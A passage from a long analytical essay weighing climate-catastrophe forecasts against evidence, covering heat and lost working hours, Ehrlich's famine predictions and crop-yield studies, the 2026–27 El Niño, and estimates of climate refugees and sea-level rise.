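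Sherwood and Huber doubted that air conditioning could protect most of humanity. They expected it to remain too expensive for billions of people, and to confine those who had it to their homes, where a power failure could kill them. The International Energy Agency found in 2018 that only 8 percent of the 2.8 billion people in the hottest countries had air conditioning. China's rapid adoption suggests that this can change within two decades when incomes rise, but only about one Indian household in ten has an air conditioner today. Many families use evaporative coolers, which blow air through wet pads and do little when the air is humid.

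The worry about power failures has proved justified. More than 1,200 people died in Karachi in June 2015 during a heatwave with long power cuts. In April 2024 the main hospital in Bamako, Mali, recorded 102 deaths in four days of extreme heat during a power shortage. Rich cities are vulnerable too, partly because their residents depend on cooling. A 2023 simulation led by Brian Stone of the Georgia Institute of Technology found that a multi-day blackout during a heatwave in Phoenix could kill about 13,000 people.

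### Lost working hours

Air conditioning can't protect people who harvest crops, lay bricks or deliver meals. Physical work can multiply the body's heat production several times, so working becomes dangerous long before resting does. America's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, or GFDL, estimates the effect with this formula:

labour capacity (%) = 100 − 25 × (WBGT − 25)^(2/3)

WBGT, or wet-bulb globe temperature, is a separate index that also accounts for sunshine and wind. Capacity is 100 percent up to a WBGT of 25°C, drops to about half at 28°C and reaches zero at 33°C. GFDL's researchers projected that the loss of capacity would double by mid-century even if governments cut emissions.

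The Lancet Countdown calculates that the world lost about 640 billion potential working hours to heat in 2024, nearly twice the 1990s average. India lost 247 billion, or around 420 for each worker, mostly in farming. These hours are "potential" because they count time when it would have been unsafe to work at full pace, whether or not people stopped. A labourer who needs the money often works anyway, and the harm is then kidney disease or an early death instead of lost wages.

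Rules on working hours can reduce the harm. In 2021 Qatar lengthened its summer ban on midday outdoor work and required employers to stop work whenever the WBGT passed 32.1°C. Qatar Red Crescent clinics treated 1,520 workers for heat illness in the summer of 2020 and 351 in 2022. Other Gulf states ban midday work only on fixed summer dates. Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 migrant workers in four Gulf countries in 2026 and concluded that protection was still inadequate, according to Nepali Times' *Climate change adds risk for migrants*.

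### What heat alone could do by 2046

Heat will not depopulate South Asia or the Gulf by 2046. At 2°C of warming, Lahore would exceed the laboratory limit for less than 2 percent of the year and Dammam for less than 3 percent. Even if the world's heat deaths tripled, they would be less than 3 percent of all deaths today, far too few to cause the large fall in life expectancy that the strict reading requires.

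The loose reading is easier to defend, at least for some regions. In the plains of Pakistan and northern India, hundreds of millions of people without air conditioning will probably have several weeks a year when outdoor work is dangerous and sleep is difficult. Paul (2026) reports in *520 million people in South Asia could face dangerous heat* that the World Bank projects the number of South Asians with a month or more of dangerous heat a year will quadruple by 2070. Those figures imply that about 130 million people already have that much.

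The wealthy Gulf states can keep their citizens cool as long as they have electricity and desalinated water, though people will spend more of the summer indoors. Their migrant workers and people in poorer places nearby will face most of the danger. In the Yemeni port of Al Hudaydah, conditions would exceed the limit for 340 hours a year at 2°C of warming, and war has wrecked much of Yemen's power supply.

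West Africa's young population will hold down the number of deaths, but its power grids are weak and it has few clinics. Eastern China has more air conditioners than households and a rapidly ageing population, so its future will probably look more like Europe's. Europe has been warming nearly twice as fast as the global average. If that continues, a summer as hot as 2026's will be close to average by the mid-2040s, and exceptional summers will be hotter than any its hospitals and power grids have had to handle so far.

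The most dangerous plausible heat event in these two decades is a long blackout during a humid heatwave in a city such as Lahore, Delhi or Karachi. It could kill tens of thousands of people within a week and would be among the worst disasters of the century. Backup power for hospitals, water pumps and cooling centres could prevent most of the deaths.

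## Famine forecasts and the world's harvests

Warming could also kill people by ruining harvests, but forecasts of mass starvation predate most worries about the climate. The most famous came from Paul Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist at Stanford University. In a 1967 article he expected "vast famines" between 1970 and 1985, according to Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). His 1968 bestseller, *The Population Bomb*, predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Smithsonian Magazine quotes his prediction that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" and that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate".

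This was an unconditional forecast with a number and a deadline. Ehrlich wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

### What happened in the 1970s

Famines struck Ethiopia, the Sahel, Bangladesh and Cambodia in that decade and killed perhaps a few million people, one or two percent of the number Ehrlich had forecast. The world death rate fell by about a fifth between 1968 and 1985. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2026), a hostile obituary that draws on Our World in Data, puts famine deaths in the 2010s at 1.1 million.

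Ehrlich was right about population, which grew by about a quarter between 1968 and 1980. He was wrong about yields. Farmers harvested about a third more grain in 1980 from only about 5 percent more land:

grain per person = land × yield ÷ population

With 1968 yields, the result would have been 1.05 × 1.00 ÷ 1.25 = 0.84, or a sixth less grain per person. Yields actually rose by about 27 percent, which gives 1.05 × 1.27 ÷ 1.25 = 1.07, or 7 percent more. Almost all of his error about the food supply was therefore in the yield term.

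Much of the rise in yields was a response to scarcity. After severe droughts in 1965 and 1966, India imported 18,000 tonnes of seed for a short-stemmed wheat that the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed in Mexico. The plants could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, so farmers could raise yields with more fertiliser. The government guaranteed prices, farmers drilled wells, and the wheat harvest nearly doubled between 1965 and 1971. Ehrlich had written that he knew no well-informed person who expected India to feed itself by 1971.

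Famine depends on who can afford food as well as on crop yields. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, its famine year, than in the years just before and after. A forecast based only on grain per person would have missed that famine, because it happened when farm labourers lost their wages to floods while the price of rice soared.

### Ehrlich's later defence

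Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had helped write the book, defended it in 2009. They admitted that the famines had been smaller than they expected, and explained that new crop varieties had spread faster than most agricultural experts thought likely. But they estimated that about 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. They also thought the book had been "much too optimistic about the future", partly because it underrated threats such as climate change.

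Three hundred million deaths over four decades is about seven million a year, an appalling toll. But the dead were largely children too weakened by chronic undernourishment to survive infections, and such deaths were already common before 1968. The sudden rise in deaths that Ehrlich forecast did not happen.

Ehrlich's death in March 2026 revived the argument. *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* accuses some obituary writers of ignoring the hundreds of millions of people whom famines have affected in recent decades. That is a fair complaint about anyone who thinks famine has ended, but "affected" covers far more people than "starved to death". Warnings like his may also have encouraged governments to invest in farming, as his admirers could argue, but India had bought its seed two years before his book came out.

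### How heat and drought cut yields

Anyone forecasting mass hunger from climate change has to show that warming will outpace this kind of response. Warmth makes most crops ripen faster, which leaves them less time to fill their grain. Heat during flowering can sterilise the pollen. Hot, dry air draws water out of the leaves until they close their pores, which shuts out the carbon dioxide the plant needs to grow.

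In 2009 the economists Wolfram Schlenker and Michael Roberts found that American maize benefits from warmth up to about 29°C and suffers badly above it. Their estimates imply roughly:

loss of yield ≈ 0.6% × degrees above 29°C × days at that temperature

Ten afternoons with six hours each at 35°C add up to two and a half full days, so they reduce the harvest by about 0.6 × 6 × 2.5 = 9 percent. They would barely change the season's average temperature.

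More rain can offset some of the yield lost to heat. A 2023 meta-analysis, *Response of Wheat, Maize, and Rice to Changes in Temperature*, found that yields fall by 4.2 percent for each degree of increase in maximum temperature and rise by 0.43 percent for each extra percent of rain. Ten percent more rain would therefore offset about one degree of warming.

In open-field experiments, raising carbon dioxide to the concentrations expected around mid-century typically increases wheat, rice and soybean yields by 10 to 20 percent. The grain contains less protein, iron and zinc, however, and maize and sorghum gain little except in drought. Irrigation protects crops by watering and cooling them. But in Punjab and on the American High Plains, farmers are pumping groundwater faster than rain replaces it.

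### How much farmers adapt

*Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) is the largest study of how farmers cope with heat. It covers yields of maize, soybeans, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum from 12,658 regions in 54 countries. These crops provide two thirds of the world's crop calories.

Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that farmers would either not adapt or adapt perfectly. Hultgren and colleagues measured how much a given amount of heat reduced yields in each kind of region. If a hot region lost less than a cool one with similar income and irrigation, they treated the difference as adaptation, regardless of what farmers there had done. They then assumed that as a place warmed and grew richer, its crops would respond more like those in places that are already hot or rich.

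| Emissions | Loss of yield in 2050 | Loss near 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, without adaptation | 8.3% | 12.7% |
| Moderate, with adaptation | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Very high, with adaptation | About 8% | About 24% |

The moderate figures come from Viglione's *Staple crops yields face 'substantial losses' in warming world* (2025), and the last row comes from the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt*. On the moderate path, rice yields fall only about 1 percent by the end of the century because rice benefits from warmer nights, while soybean yields fall 22 percent. Adaptation reduces Africa's loss from 16 to 11.6 percent but barely changes North America's loss of about 21 percent. Farmers in the rich grain belts have chosen varieties that yield the most in mild weather, and hardier ones would yield less in good years.

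Some headlines made the danger seem closer. Forbes wrote that the United States and Europe faced a "40% Drop In Food Production", but losses that large apply to rich grain regions around 2100 if emissions keep rising. One of the researchers, Solomon Hsiang, compared 3°C of warming to everyone giving up breakfast. His comparison uses the study's estimate that each degree of warming removes 120 kilocalories per person per day. Dividing the same total loss among today's population would give about 180 kilocalories each. The 120 figure matches a population of about 12.6 billion, which the study's economic scenario reaches in 2100.

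These losses are also not cuts from today's harvest. Niranjan reported in The Guardian that the comparison is with a hypothetical world in which warming stopped in the early 2000s. About half the warming expected between then and 2050 has already happened, so the further loss by 2046 should be about 4 percent. Over the same 20 years the population will grow by about 14 percent. Whether people have more or less food then depends mainly on how fast farmers raise yields in other ways:

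| Growth in yields before further warming | Harvest in 2046, after a 4% climate loss | Harvest per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | +6% | −7% |
| 1% a year | +17% | +3% |
| 1.5% a year | +29% | +13% |

The table assumes no new farmland. World cereal yields have recently grown by 1 to 1.5 percent a year despite the warming, so the average harvest per person will probably not fall. But the margin is small, so a long slump in plant breeding or fertiliser use would matter more than the climate loss.

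Farmers could do better than Hultgren and colleagues expect. Minoli, Jägermeyr and colleagues (2022), in *Global crop yields can be lifted by timely adaptation of growing periods*, calculated that well-timed sowing and varieties suited to the new seasons could raise yields by about 12 percent compared with not adapting. Hultgren's estimate is based instead on what farmers have done in the past. Jyoti Singh, a crop modeller at Columbia University, praised Hultgren's dataset but told Viglione that a model built on past data cannot cover every possible future. For example, it can't account for a drought-proof maize or a kind of heat that no farmer has faced.

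Farmers can also make up for lost yields by planting more land. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread land-use change may be caused by adaptation to climate-induced yield reductions*, projected that on a middling emissions path, this would expand cropland by about 8 percent, or 1.2 million square kilometres. Much of the new cropland would replace forest, grassland and pasture.

### When several grain regions fail together

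Farmers and traders have time to respond to gradual losses, but not to a single year of terrible harvests. Weather already explains more than a third of the yearly variation in yields of major crops, according to *Addressing global hotspots of drought-related crop production losses*. The world also relies on a few crops, and a handful of countries export most of the surplus.

In 2018 the climate scientist Michelle Tigchelaar and her colleagues studied the four largest maize exporters, which supply 87 percent of global exports. They found almost no chance in the recent climate that all four would lose more than 10 percent of their harvest in the same year. With 2°C of warming and no hardier varieties, the chance rose to 7 percent a year, and with 4°C it rose to 86 percent. If the chance climbed steadily from zero now to 7 percent in 2046, the odds of at least one such year by then would be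 roughly even. The true odds are probably lower, because the risk grows slowly at first.

Franziska Gaupp and her colleagues got a much higher figure in 2019, a 54 percent risk of maize failing in all the main growing regions with 2°C of warming, up from 6 percent in the past. But they counted a region as failing when its weather crossed a threshold linked to poor yields, a much milder event than losing a tenth of the crop. Kai Kornhuber and his colleagues showed in 2023 that models underestimate how often a wavy jet stream damages harvests on several continents at once, so Tigchelaar's figures could also be too low.

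Even the disaster she describes would be smaller than it sounds. The four exporters grow about half the world's maize, so losing a tenth of their crop would remove around 60 million tonnes, or 2 percent of the world's cereal harvest. American ethanol plants use more than twice that much maize each year.

Governments can turn such a shortage into a crisis by hoarding. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that export restrictions and similar policies caused about 45 percent of the rise in rice prices and nearly 30 percent of the rise in wheat prices between 2006 and 2008. World stocks equal roughly 30 percent of a year's use, but China holds about half of them and might not sell.

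### How many people are hungry

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) expects the world to harvest 3 billion tonnes of cereals in 2026. That is 1.7 percent less than in 2025 but still about a kilogram a day per person, though a large part of it is used for animal feed and biofuel. FAO's food price index was 132 in November, 5.4 percent higher than a year earlier but about 18 percent below its peak in March 2022.

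Hunger has been falling slowly. The latest official estimates, in WHO's *UN report* (2026), are that 645 million people, or 7.8 percent of humanity, were undernourished in 2025, down from 8.6 percent in 2022. But 61 million more people were hungry than in 2019, before the pandemic, according to IPES-Food's *UN Hunger Report 2026* (2026), a statement by a panel of food experts.

People are undernourished when they regularly get too little energy from food for an active, healthy life. Aid agencies also count people in acute hunger, who need urgent help because they are missing meals or selling their tools and animals to eat. Action Against Hunger's *Acute Hunger Has Doubled Worldwide in Last Decade* reports 266 million people in acute hunger in 47 countries and territories. The agencies have changed which places they cover, so the doubling is less certain than the present total. The two counts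 overlap but measure different things, so one can fall while the other rises.

A broader measure covers people who sometimes have to eat less or worse food than they need. In 2025, that was about 2.1 billion people, or 25.8 percent of humanity.

### War, prices and weather in recent famines

The international scale defines famine as at least a fifth of households having an extreme lack of food, 30 percent of young children being acutely malnourished, and two hunger-related deaths a day for every 10,000 people. Between 2011 and 2025, experts confirmed famine in Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Gaza, all of which were at war.

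| Crisis | War and politics | Prices and aid | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 2011 | Militants blocked aid | Food prices soared and donors responded late | Severe drought |
| South Sudan, 2017 | Civil war, the main cause | The currency collapsed | A minor factor |
| Southern Madagascar, 2021 (no famine declared) | No war | Deep poverty and pandemic job losses | Worst drought in decades |
| Somalia, 2022 (no famine declared) | Fighting restricted aid | War in Ukraine raised wheat prices, but large-scale aid arrived | Five failed rainy seasons |
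| Sudan, from 2024 | Civil war and sieges, the main cause | Markets collapsed and aid fell short | A minor factor |
| Gaza, 2025 | War and Israel's restrictions on aid, the main cause | Prices soared as food ran out | Not a factor |

Drought is not always evidence of climate change either. UN officials described Madagascar's crisis as the first famine caused by climate change, but World Weather Attribution, a group that studies the causes of extreme weather, found that warming had at most a small effect on the lack of rain. The same group concluded that warming had made the drought behind Somalia's 2022 crisis at least 100 times more likely, mainly because hotter air dried the soil. The crisis caused about 43,000 deaths in Somalia that year. A shorter drought in 2011 had killed about 260,000 people there, and the difference was largely due to aid.

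In 2026 war has again done more harm than weather. Fighting in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, cutting supplies of fuel and nitrogen fertiliser. In June, the World Food Programme's *New FAO-WFP report warns worsening hunger puts 13 hotspots at significant risk* listed six places of the highest concern, all with armed conflicts: Sudan, South Sudan, Yemen, Palestine and the newly added northeast Nigeria and Somalia.

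### The El Niño of 2026–27

This El Niño, the strongest on record, is a severe test of the food system. It began after good harvests but during a fertiliser shortage and deep cuts in foreign aid. The UN launched an appeal in June, before most of the damage, according to *UN launches unprecedented El Niño 'anticipatory appeal' as 'Godzilla' fears mount* (Stoddard, 2026).

The largest threat is probably in southern Africa, where El Niño usually reduces the summer rain that maize needs. In the milder El Niño of 2023–24, Zambia lost more than half its maize and South Africa about a fifth. allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) warns that drought, rising costs and shrinking aid could deepen hunger across the region in 2027. So far the season has gone better than many feared. South Africa entered it with full silos after a record harvest, and *SA's crops get an early boost despite El Niño fears*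 (Sihlobo, 2026) reported at the end of November that rain had improved the country's soils and reservoirs. Yet FAO thinks South African farmers may plant about 10 percent less maize because of the weather risk and the cost of fertiliser and fuel. The outcome won't be clear until the harvest, from April to June.

El Niño often weakens India's summer monsoon. In 2009 the country had 22 percent less monsoon rain than normal, and its rice harvest fell by about a tenth. FAO's November *Food Outlook* forecasts that world rice production will fall for the first time in four seasons, which it attributes to low profits as well as El Niño. Rice prices rose by 4.8 percent that month as Asian countries bought more. World rice stocks may still be the second largest on record, so the main danger is another export ban like India's in 2023, which drove prices abroad to their highest in 15 years. India's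 sugar mills started the season well, but forecasters have since lowered their full-year estimates.

Southeast Asia usually turns dry as well, which threatens rice in Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines. Malaysia has so far produced more palm oil than traders expected, but this is only mildly reassuring because oil palms can take a year or more to show the effects of drought.

El Niño tends to lengthen the midsummer dry spell in Central America's Dry Corridor, a belt of poor hill farms from Guatemala to Nicaragua. After the drought of 2015, about 3.5 million people there needed food aid. Farther south, the warm sea has sharply reduced Peru's catch of anchoveta, a small fish that feeds farmed salmon and shrimp. But El Niño usually brings more rain to Argentina, where FAO expects a strong maize crop.

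World cereal supplies have held up so far. In June, MercoPress' *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline* (2026) reported a forecast of 2,982 million tonnes for 2026, and FAO has since raised it by 18 million. But most of that grain was growing before El Niño peaked, so the 2027 harvest will be a better test of its effects. The El Niño of 2015–16 affected more than 60 million people. If this one left that many more people undernourished, the global undernourishment rate would rise from 7.8 to about 8.5 percent, still slightly below the 2022 level.

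### Africa and Latin America to 2046

Sub-Saharan Africa has the greatest risk of worse hunger over the next two decades. Its population will probably grow from about 1.3 billion to nearly two billion, and farmers irrigate only about one twentieth of its cropland. Across all of Africa, about 309 million people, a fifth of the population, are already undernourished. If that share stayed the same, population growth would raise the number to around 460 million by 2046. If drought, war and debt raised the share to 30 percent, the number would be close to 700 million.

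Cassava is a particular concern, because poor families rely on it when maize fails. It provides 175.5 kilocalories per person per day in the region, according to *Research neglect of root system architecture in root and tuber crops*. Hultgren and colleagues project that cassava yields there could fall by 40 percent by 2100 with very high emissions. The average person would lose about 70 kilocalories a day, but the loss would be far greater in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, where many people eat cassava at most meals.

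The region also has the most room to raise its cereal yields, which are less than half the world average, mainly because farmers use little fertiliser and plant older varieties. Doubling those yields would outweigh any climate loss projected for 2046, and India managed a faster rise in wheat within ten years. But India had a government that could build roads, buy grain and guarantee prices across most of the country, which Sudan, Somalia and eastern Congo lack today.

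Latin America is in a much stronger position. It exports large amounts of food, hunger has been falling, and Hultgren and colleagues expect adaptation to offset 61 percent of South America's losses by the end of the century. Its hunger comes mostly from poverty and violence. About half of Haitians face acute hunger, largely because gangs control the roads and markets. By 2046 Central America's Dry Corridor will probably have more failed harvests, and more of its farmers will leave for the cities or the United States.

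On the strict reading, mass hunger would have to affect more than four and a half billion people for years. That is seven times the number undernourished today and about 17 times the number in acute hunger. Around 1970, when Ehrlich's forecast was new, roughly a quarter of humanity was undernourished by FAO's older estimates, so the share would have to be twice what it was then. The UN agencies expect the number of undernourished people to fall to between 510 and 520 million by 2030, though they have not allowed for El Niño. No crop study projects losses close to what would be needed to cause hunger on the scale of the strict reading. That would take several failed world harvests in a row, with exporting countries halting food exports each time.

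## Rising seas and the forecast of fifty million climate refugees

In October 2005, experts at the United Nations University warned that environmental damage would create up to 50 million refugees by 2010. The number matched an estimate by Norman Myers, an environmental scientist at Oxford. *Environmental Refugees*, his paper for a European security forum that May, estimated that there were at least 25 million such refugees in 1995 and said the number "could well double" by 2010.

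Myers counted people as refugees if they could no longer make a secure living because of drought, soil erosion, deforestation and similar problems, combined with poverty and population growth. They did not need to have crossed a border. He placed 16 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, 6 million in China and 2 million in Mexico. The remaining million had lost their homes to dams and other public works. Those in China had left the land because decades of population growth had made plots scarce. Even by Myers's account, then, climate change caused only part of this displacement.

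### How an estimate became a UN forecast

The estimate lost its qualifications as other people repeated it. Myers's "could well double" became "will create up to 50 million" in Resilience's *50m environmental refugees by end of decade, UN warns* (2005). The headline of Mongabay's *Environmental refugees to top 50 million in 5 years* (2005) dropped the "up to". The university also warned that the aquifer under Sana'a, Yemen's capital, might run dry by 2010. Sana'a has since grown to more than three million people and still depends on groundwater from ever deeper wells.

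Then the French newspaper *Le Monde diplomatique* published a map of the regions most at risk, now calling the refugees "climate" refugees. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put the map on its website. In April 2011 the writer Gavin Atkins pointed out that many of the marked places were gaining people, and UNEP took the map down. A spokesman told *Der Spiegel* that "it is not a UNEP prediction", according to Climate Diplomacy. UNEP's head, Achim Steiner, said the media had wrongly attributed the findings to his agency and the UN, IISD reports. UNEP had not made the forecast, but another UN body had announced the same number to the press.

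### Population in the places marked

*Hey UN, what happened to 50 million* (2011), a blog that reposted Atkins's article, lists some of the census results he found. Fuller figures from national censuses show the same pattern:

| Place | Earlier census | Census near 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon Islands | 409,000 (1999) | 516,000 | +26% |
| Bahamas | 304,000 (2000) | 351,000 | +16% |
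| Seychelles | 82,000 (2002) | 88,000 | +8% |
| Saint Lucia | 157,000 (2001) | 166,000 | +5% |
| Shenzhen, China | 7.0 million (2000) | 10.4 million | +48% |

A population can grow even while people are leaving, if there are enough births. In the Seychelles, births exceeded deaths by about 1 percent of the population a year, which accounts for nearly all the growth. A few people may have moved away, but there was no exodus. Shenzhen is stronger evidence against the map, because most of its new residents were migrants who chose to move to a low-lying coast.

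Nobody counted environmental refugees, so the size of the error is unknown. Carbon Brief's *Missing migrants* (2011) reports that Stephen Castles, a migration scholar at Oxford, told the BBC the figure was "absolute nonsense". Myers replied that he had interviewed governments and scientists and visited refugee camps, and that his number was "very cautious".

### Exposed people and people who leave

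Castles thought that Myers had found the areas a rising sea would affect and assumed that everyone there would go. Hannah Smith, who worked on refugees for a British climate charity, likewise told Carbon Brief that his totals represented the people exposed to climate risks. Myers's paper partly supports this criticism. He defended his 25 million as conservative by pointing to 135 million people threatened by severe desertification and 550 million who were chronically short of water. Those are counts of exposure, and a forecast of migration needs a second number:

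people who leave = people exposed × share who leave because of the hazard

The share of people on threatened land who leave can be very small. In 2019 Scott Kulp and Benjamin Strauss of Climate Central, an American research group, estimated that about 110 million people already live on land below the high-tide line. Most of them stay because dikes, pumps and natural barriers keep the water out. If 2 percent left, there would be about 2 million migrants, and if half left there would be 55 million.

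Myers also forecast that as many as 200 million people could be "overtaken" by failed monsoons, droughts and coastal floods once global warming took hold. "Overtaken" could describe anyone a flood reaches, though he probably meant refugees. Forced Migration Review and Carbon Brief both changed the word to "displaced" when they quoted the sentence.

### The World Bank's 216 million

The World Bank's *Groundswell Part II* (2021) projects that up to 216 million people could move within their own countries by 2050 because of climate change. This estimate is much better than Myers's because it is based on a model of how many people would leave.

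They divided each country into squares about 14 kilometres wide and calculated how water supplies and harvests in each would change:

index = (average for the decade − average for 1970–2010) ÷ average for 1970–2010

A valley whose rivers carry 20 percent less water than before scores −0.2. This makes it less attractive in the model, which then projects fewer people there by 2050 and more elsewhere. The researchers ran the model with and without climate change and added up the differences in the squares that gained people. If climate change cuts the valley's projected population from 100,000 to 90,000 and raises a city's by 10,000, that counts as 10,000 climate migrants.

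The total depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption behind the 216 million | Likely effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Very high emissions and slow, unequal development | Raises it |
| Farming and water management stay as they were in 2005 | Raises it |
| By 2050 every coast loses the land less than 2 metres above today's sea | Raises it |
| People respond to water and harvests as they did in 1990–2010 | Unclear |
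| Floods, cyclones and heat have no direct effect | Lowers it |
| No count of moves abroad or shorter than 14 kilometres | Lowers it |

The coastal assumption is especially harsh because only about 20 to 30 centimetres of the 2 metres is sea-level rise, and the rest is storm surge. Land that floods in a bad storm is dangerous, but people often keep living there. The researchers chose 2 metres partly because smaller rises would hardly have shown up in such large squares.

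Alex de Sherbinin, one of the lead researchers, told NASA that it was "a big assumption" that people would stay as sensitive to the climate as they had been. *New Climate Migration Modelling Puts a Human Face on Climate Impacts* (de Sherbinin, 2021) had already warned, when the report came out, that the real numbers would almost certainly differ from the projections. With low emissions, the Bank's total falls as low as 44 million. The model leaves out rich countries and the Middle East, where war had displaced so many Syrians and Yemenis that the researchers had no reliable starting population.

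Even 216 million would be little more than 2 percent of the world's population in 2050. China's 2020 census found about 376 million people living away from where they were registered, mostly because they had moved for work. That migration caused hardship, but it also helped make China richer. The migrants in the World Bank's projection would be moving because their homes had become worse places to live, so their prospects would depend more on whether the cities they reached had jobs and housing.

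### What the 1.2 billion counts

The figure of 1.2 billion comes from the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank in Sydney. The headline of its press release, *Over one billion people at threat of being displaced by 2050* (2020), was easy to misread, and a newspaper then reported that the climate crisis could displace 1.2 billion people.

The institute later corrected this in *Ecological displacements are not climate displacements*, on its Vision of Humanity website. About 740 million people live in countries that will face shortages of food or water, and about a billion live in countries at high risk from natural disasters. Many countries are on both lists, so the combined total is 1.2 billion. The institute counted the entire population of 31 countries that it thought too fragile to cope, treated population growth as one of the threats, and did not estimate how many people would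 leave.

### Movements and people

The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC) keeps the best records of how many people disasters displace within their own countries. Its *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) gives 29.9 million disaster displacements in 2025, down from 45.8 million in 2024. Each displacement is one forced move, so a family of five that flees three typhoons in a year counts as fifteen displacements. The Philippines alone had 10.7 million.

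Many of these moves are short and save lives. About 1.5 million of the 2025 total were Chileans, nearly all of whom moved to higher ground during a tsunami alert and soon went home. An earthquake off Russia triggered the alert, so it had nothing to do with climate. Storms and floods caused most of the other displacements.

At the end of 2025, 13.6 million people were living away from their homes because of disasters, less than half the number of disaster displacements during the year. Another 68.6 million were displaced by conflict and violence. Bangladesh had only 105,000 disaster displacements in 2025, but about 5 million people there were still displaced after earlier disasters.

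Disaster displacements averaged 23 million a year from 2016 to 2020 and 32 million from 2021 to 2025. Better records and more evacuations probably explain some of the increase, so it is a poor measure of climate change. Even if the recent average doubled by 2046, disasters would displace less than 1 percent of the world's population in a typical year.

### People too poor to leave

Displacement can also be low because people who are suffering cannot afford to move. The economists Cristina Cattaneo and Giovanni Peri studied migration from 115 countries between 1960 and 2000. In middle-income countries, rising temperatures led more people to move to cities or abroad. In the poorest countries, fewer people moved as temperatures rose, probably because poor harvests had left them without the money to do so.

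A 2008 experiment in northern Bangladesh tested this more directly. Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak offered poor rural families about $8.50, roughly the price of a return bus ticket, if one member left to look for work during the hungry season before the rice harvest. The offer led 22 percent of families to send someone who would otherwise have stayed, and the families ate noticeably better. But a charity later tried the idea on a much larger scale without the same results, so the cost of travel is evidently not the only obstacle to migration.

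This makes the number of migrants an unreliable measure of harm. A drought that traps a million people in villages without enough food can do more harm than one that drives them to a city, but the trapped people aren't counted as migrants.

### How fast the sea is rising

The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because melting glaciers and ice sheets add to it. *The rate of global sea level rise doubled during the past three decades* reports that the sea rose 111 millimetres between 1993 and 2023, and the rate increased from about 2.1 to 4.5 millimetres a year.

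Sea-level rise varies a lot from year to year. NASA (2026) found that the sea rose only 0.8 millimetres in 2025, after 5.9 in 2024, because La Niña, the cool phase of the Pacific cycle, brought extra rain to the Amazon basin. That water soon runs back to the sea. El Niño usually has the opposite effect, so the next few annual figures may look alarming.

AVISO, a French satellite-data service, estimates that the rate grows by 0.8 millimetres a year each decade, give or take 0.4. Starting from 4.5 millimetres a year, the rise over 20 years would be:

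rise = rate × time + ½ × acceleration × time²

4.5 × 20 + ½ × 0.08 × 20² = 106 mm

That is about 11 centimetres by the end of 2046. The acceleration contributes less than 2 of those centimetres, although Bendell cites the rising sea as a sign of runaway change. ESA's *Global sea level rise is not steady* describes a 2026 study that found the rate of rise jumped from 2.9 to 4.1 millimetres a year around 2012, and linked the jump mainly to natural climate cycles. If the rate has been steady since then and remains so, the sea will rise by only about 8 centimetres.

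In Spratt and Dunlop's scenario, the sea rises by half a metre by 2050. Even if that rise is measured from 2000, the sea would have to rise about 17 millimetres a year from now on, nearly four times the present rate. The top of the IPCC's range for 2050 was about 40 centimetres above the 1995–2014 average when it allowed for poorly understood ways in which ice sheets might break up.

Earlier projections were accurate but slightly low. In 1996 the IPCC's most likely figure for sea-level rise over the next three decades was 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9, according to heise online's *Climate change*. The panel underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something else by about 1. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found that regional projections agreed with measurements across 96 percent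 of the ocean, once the effect of natural swings had been removed. The ice-sheet error is worrying because melting ice will probably matter more later in the century.

Even an eleven-centimetre rise can worsen flooding, because floods then start from a higher sea level. In 2017, Sean Vitousek and colleagues found that a rise of 10 to 20 centimetres would more than double the frequency of extreme water levels in the tropics.

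### Bangladesh

Bangladesh has so far gained land, although people often picture it shrinking as the sea covers its low coast. Its rivers carry about a billion tonnes of mud and sand a year, and satellite images analysed in Dhaka showed a net gain of roughly 20 square kilometres a year between the 1970s and the 2000s. Families who lose land to erosion are seldom compensated by this growth, since the new land usually forms elsewhere and belongs to someone else.

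In the 1960s engineers built embankments around much of the southwestern delta. The embankments kept out the tides, but also the mud that had been raising the land, and some enclosed islands now lie more than a metre lower than the ground outside. When Cyclone Aila broke the embankments in 2009, parts of the area stayed under tidal water for nearly two years. Farmers and engineers have let the tides back into some low basins so that mud can build them up again.

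Estimates of how many Bangladeshis will move differ widely. A 2018 model by Kyle Davis and colleagues projected that permanent flooding by the sea would displace about 900,000 people by 2050. The World Bank's first *Groundswell* report, published the same year, projected up to 13.3 million climate migrants in the country, mostly because of failing water supplies and harvests. Both estimates may understate the effect of salt. Joyce Chen and Valerie Mueller found in 2018 that salty soil drove farming families to move within Bangladesh, whereas floods alone had little effect. Many farmers switched to raising shrimp, which takes fewer workers than growing rice.

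Storm surges are a greater threat to life than the slow rise of the sea, and Bangladesh has become far better at surviving them. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people. Before Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the authorities moved about 2.4 million people to safety, and fewer than 50 died in the country. Amphan added millions to that year's displacement figures largely because people were warned and evacuated in time.

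### Pacific atolls

Atolls are rings of coral islands, most only a metre or two above the sea. The three independent atoll states of the Pacific, Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Marshall Islands, have fewer than 200,000 people between them. Their fate matters greatly for justice, but it has almost no effect on whether most of humanity lives in a dystopia.

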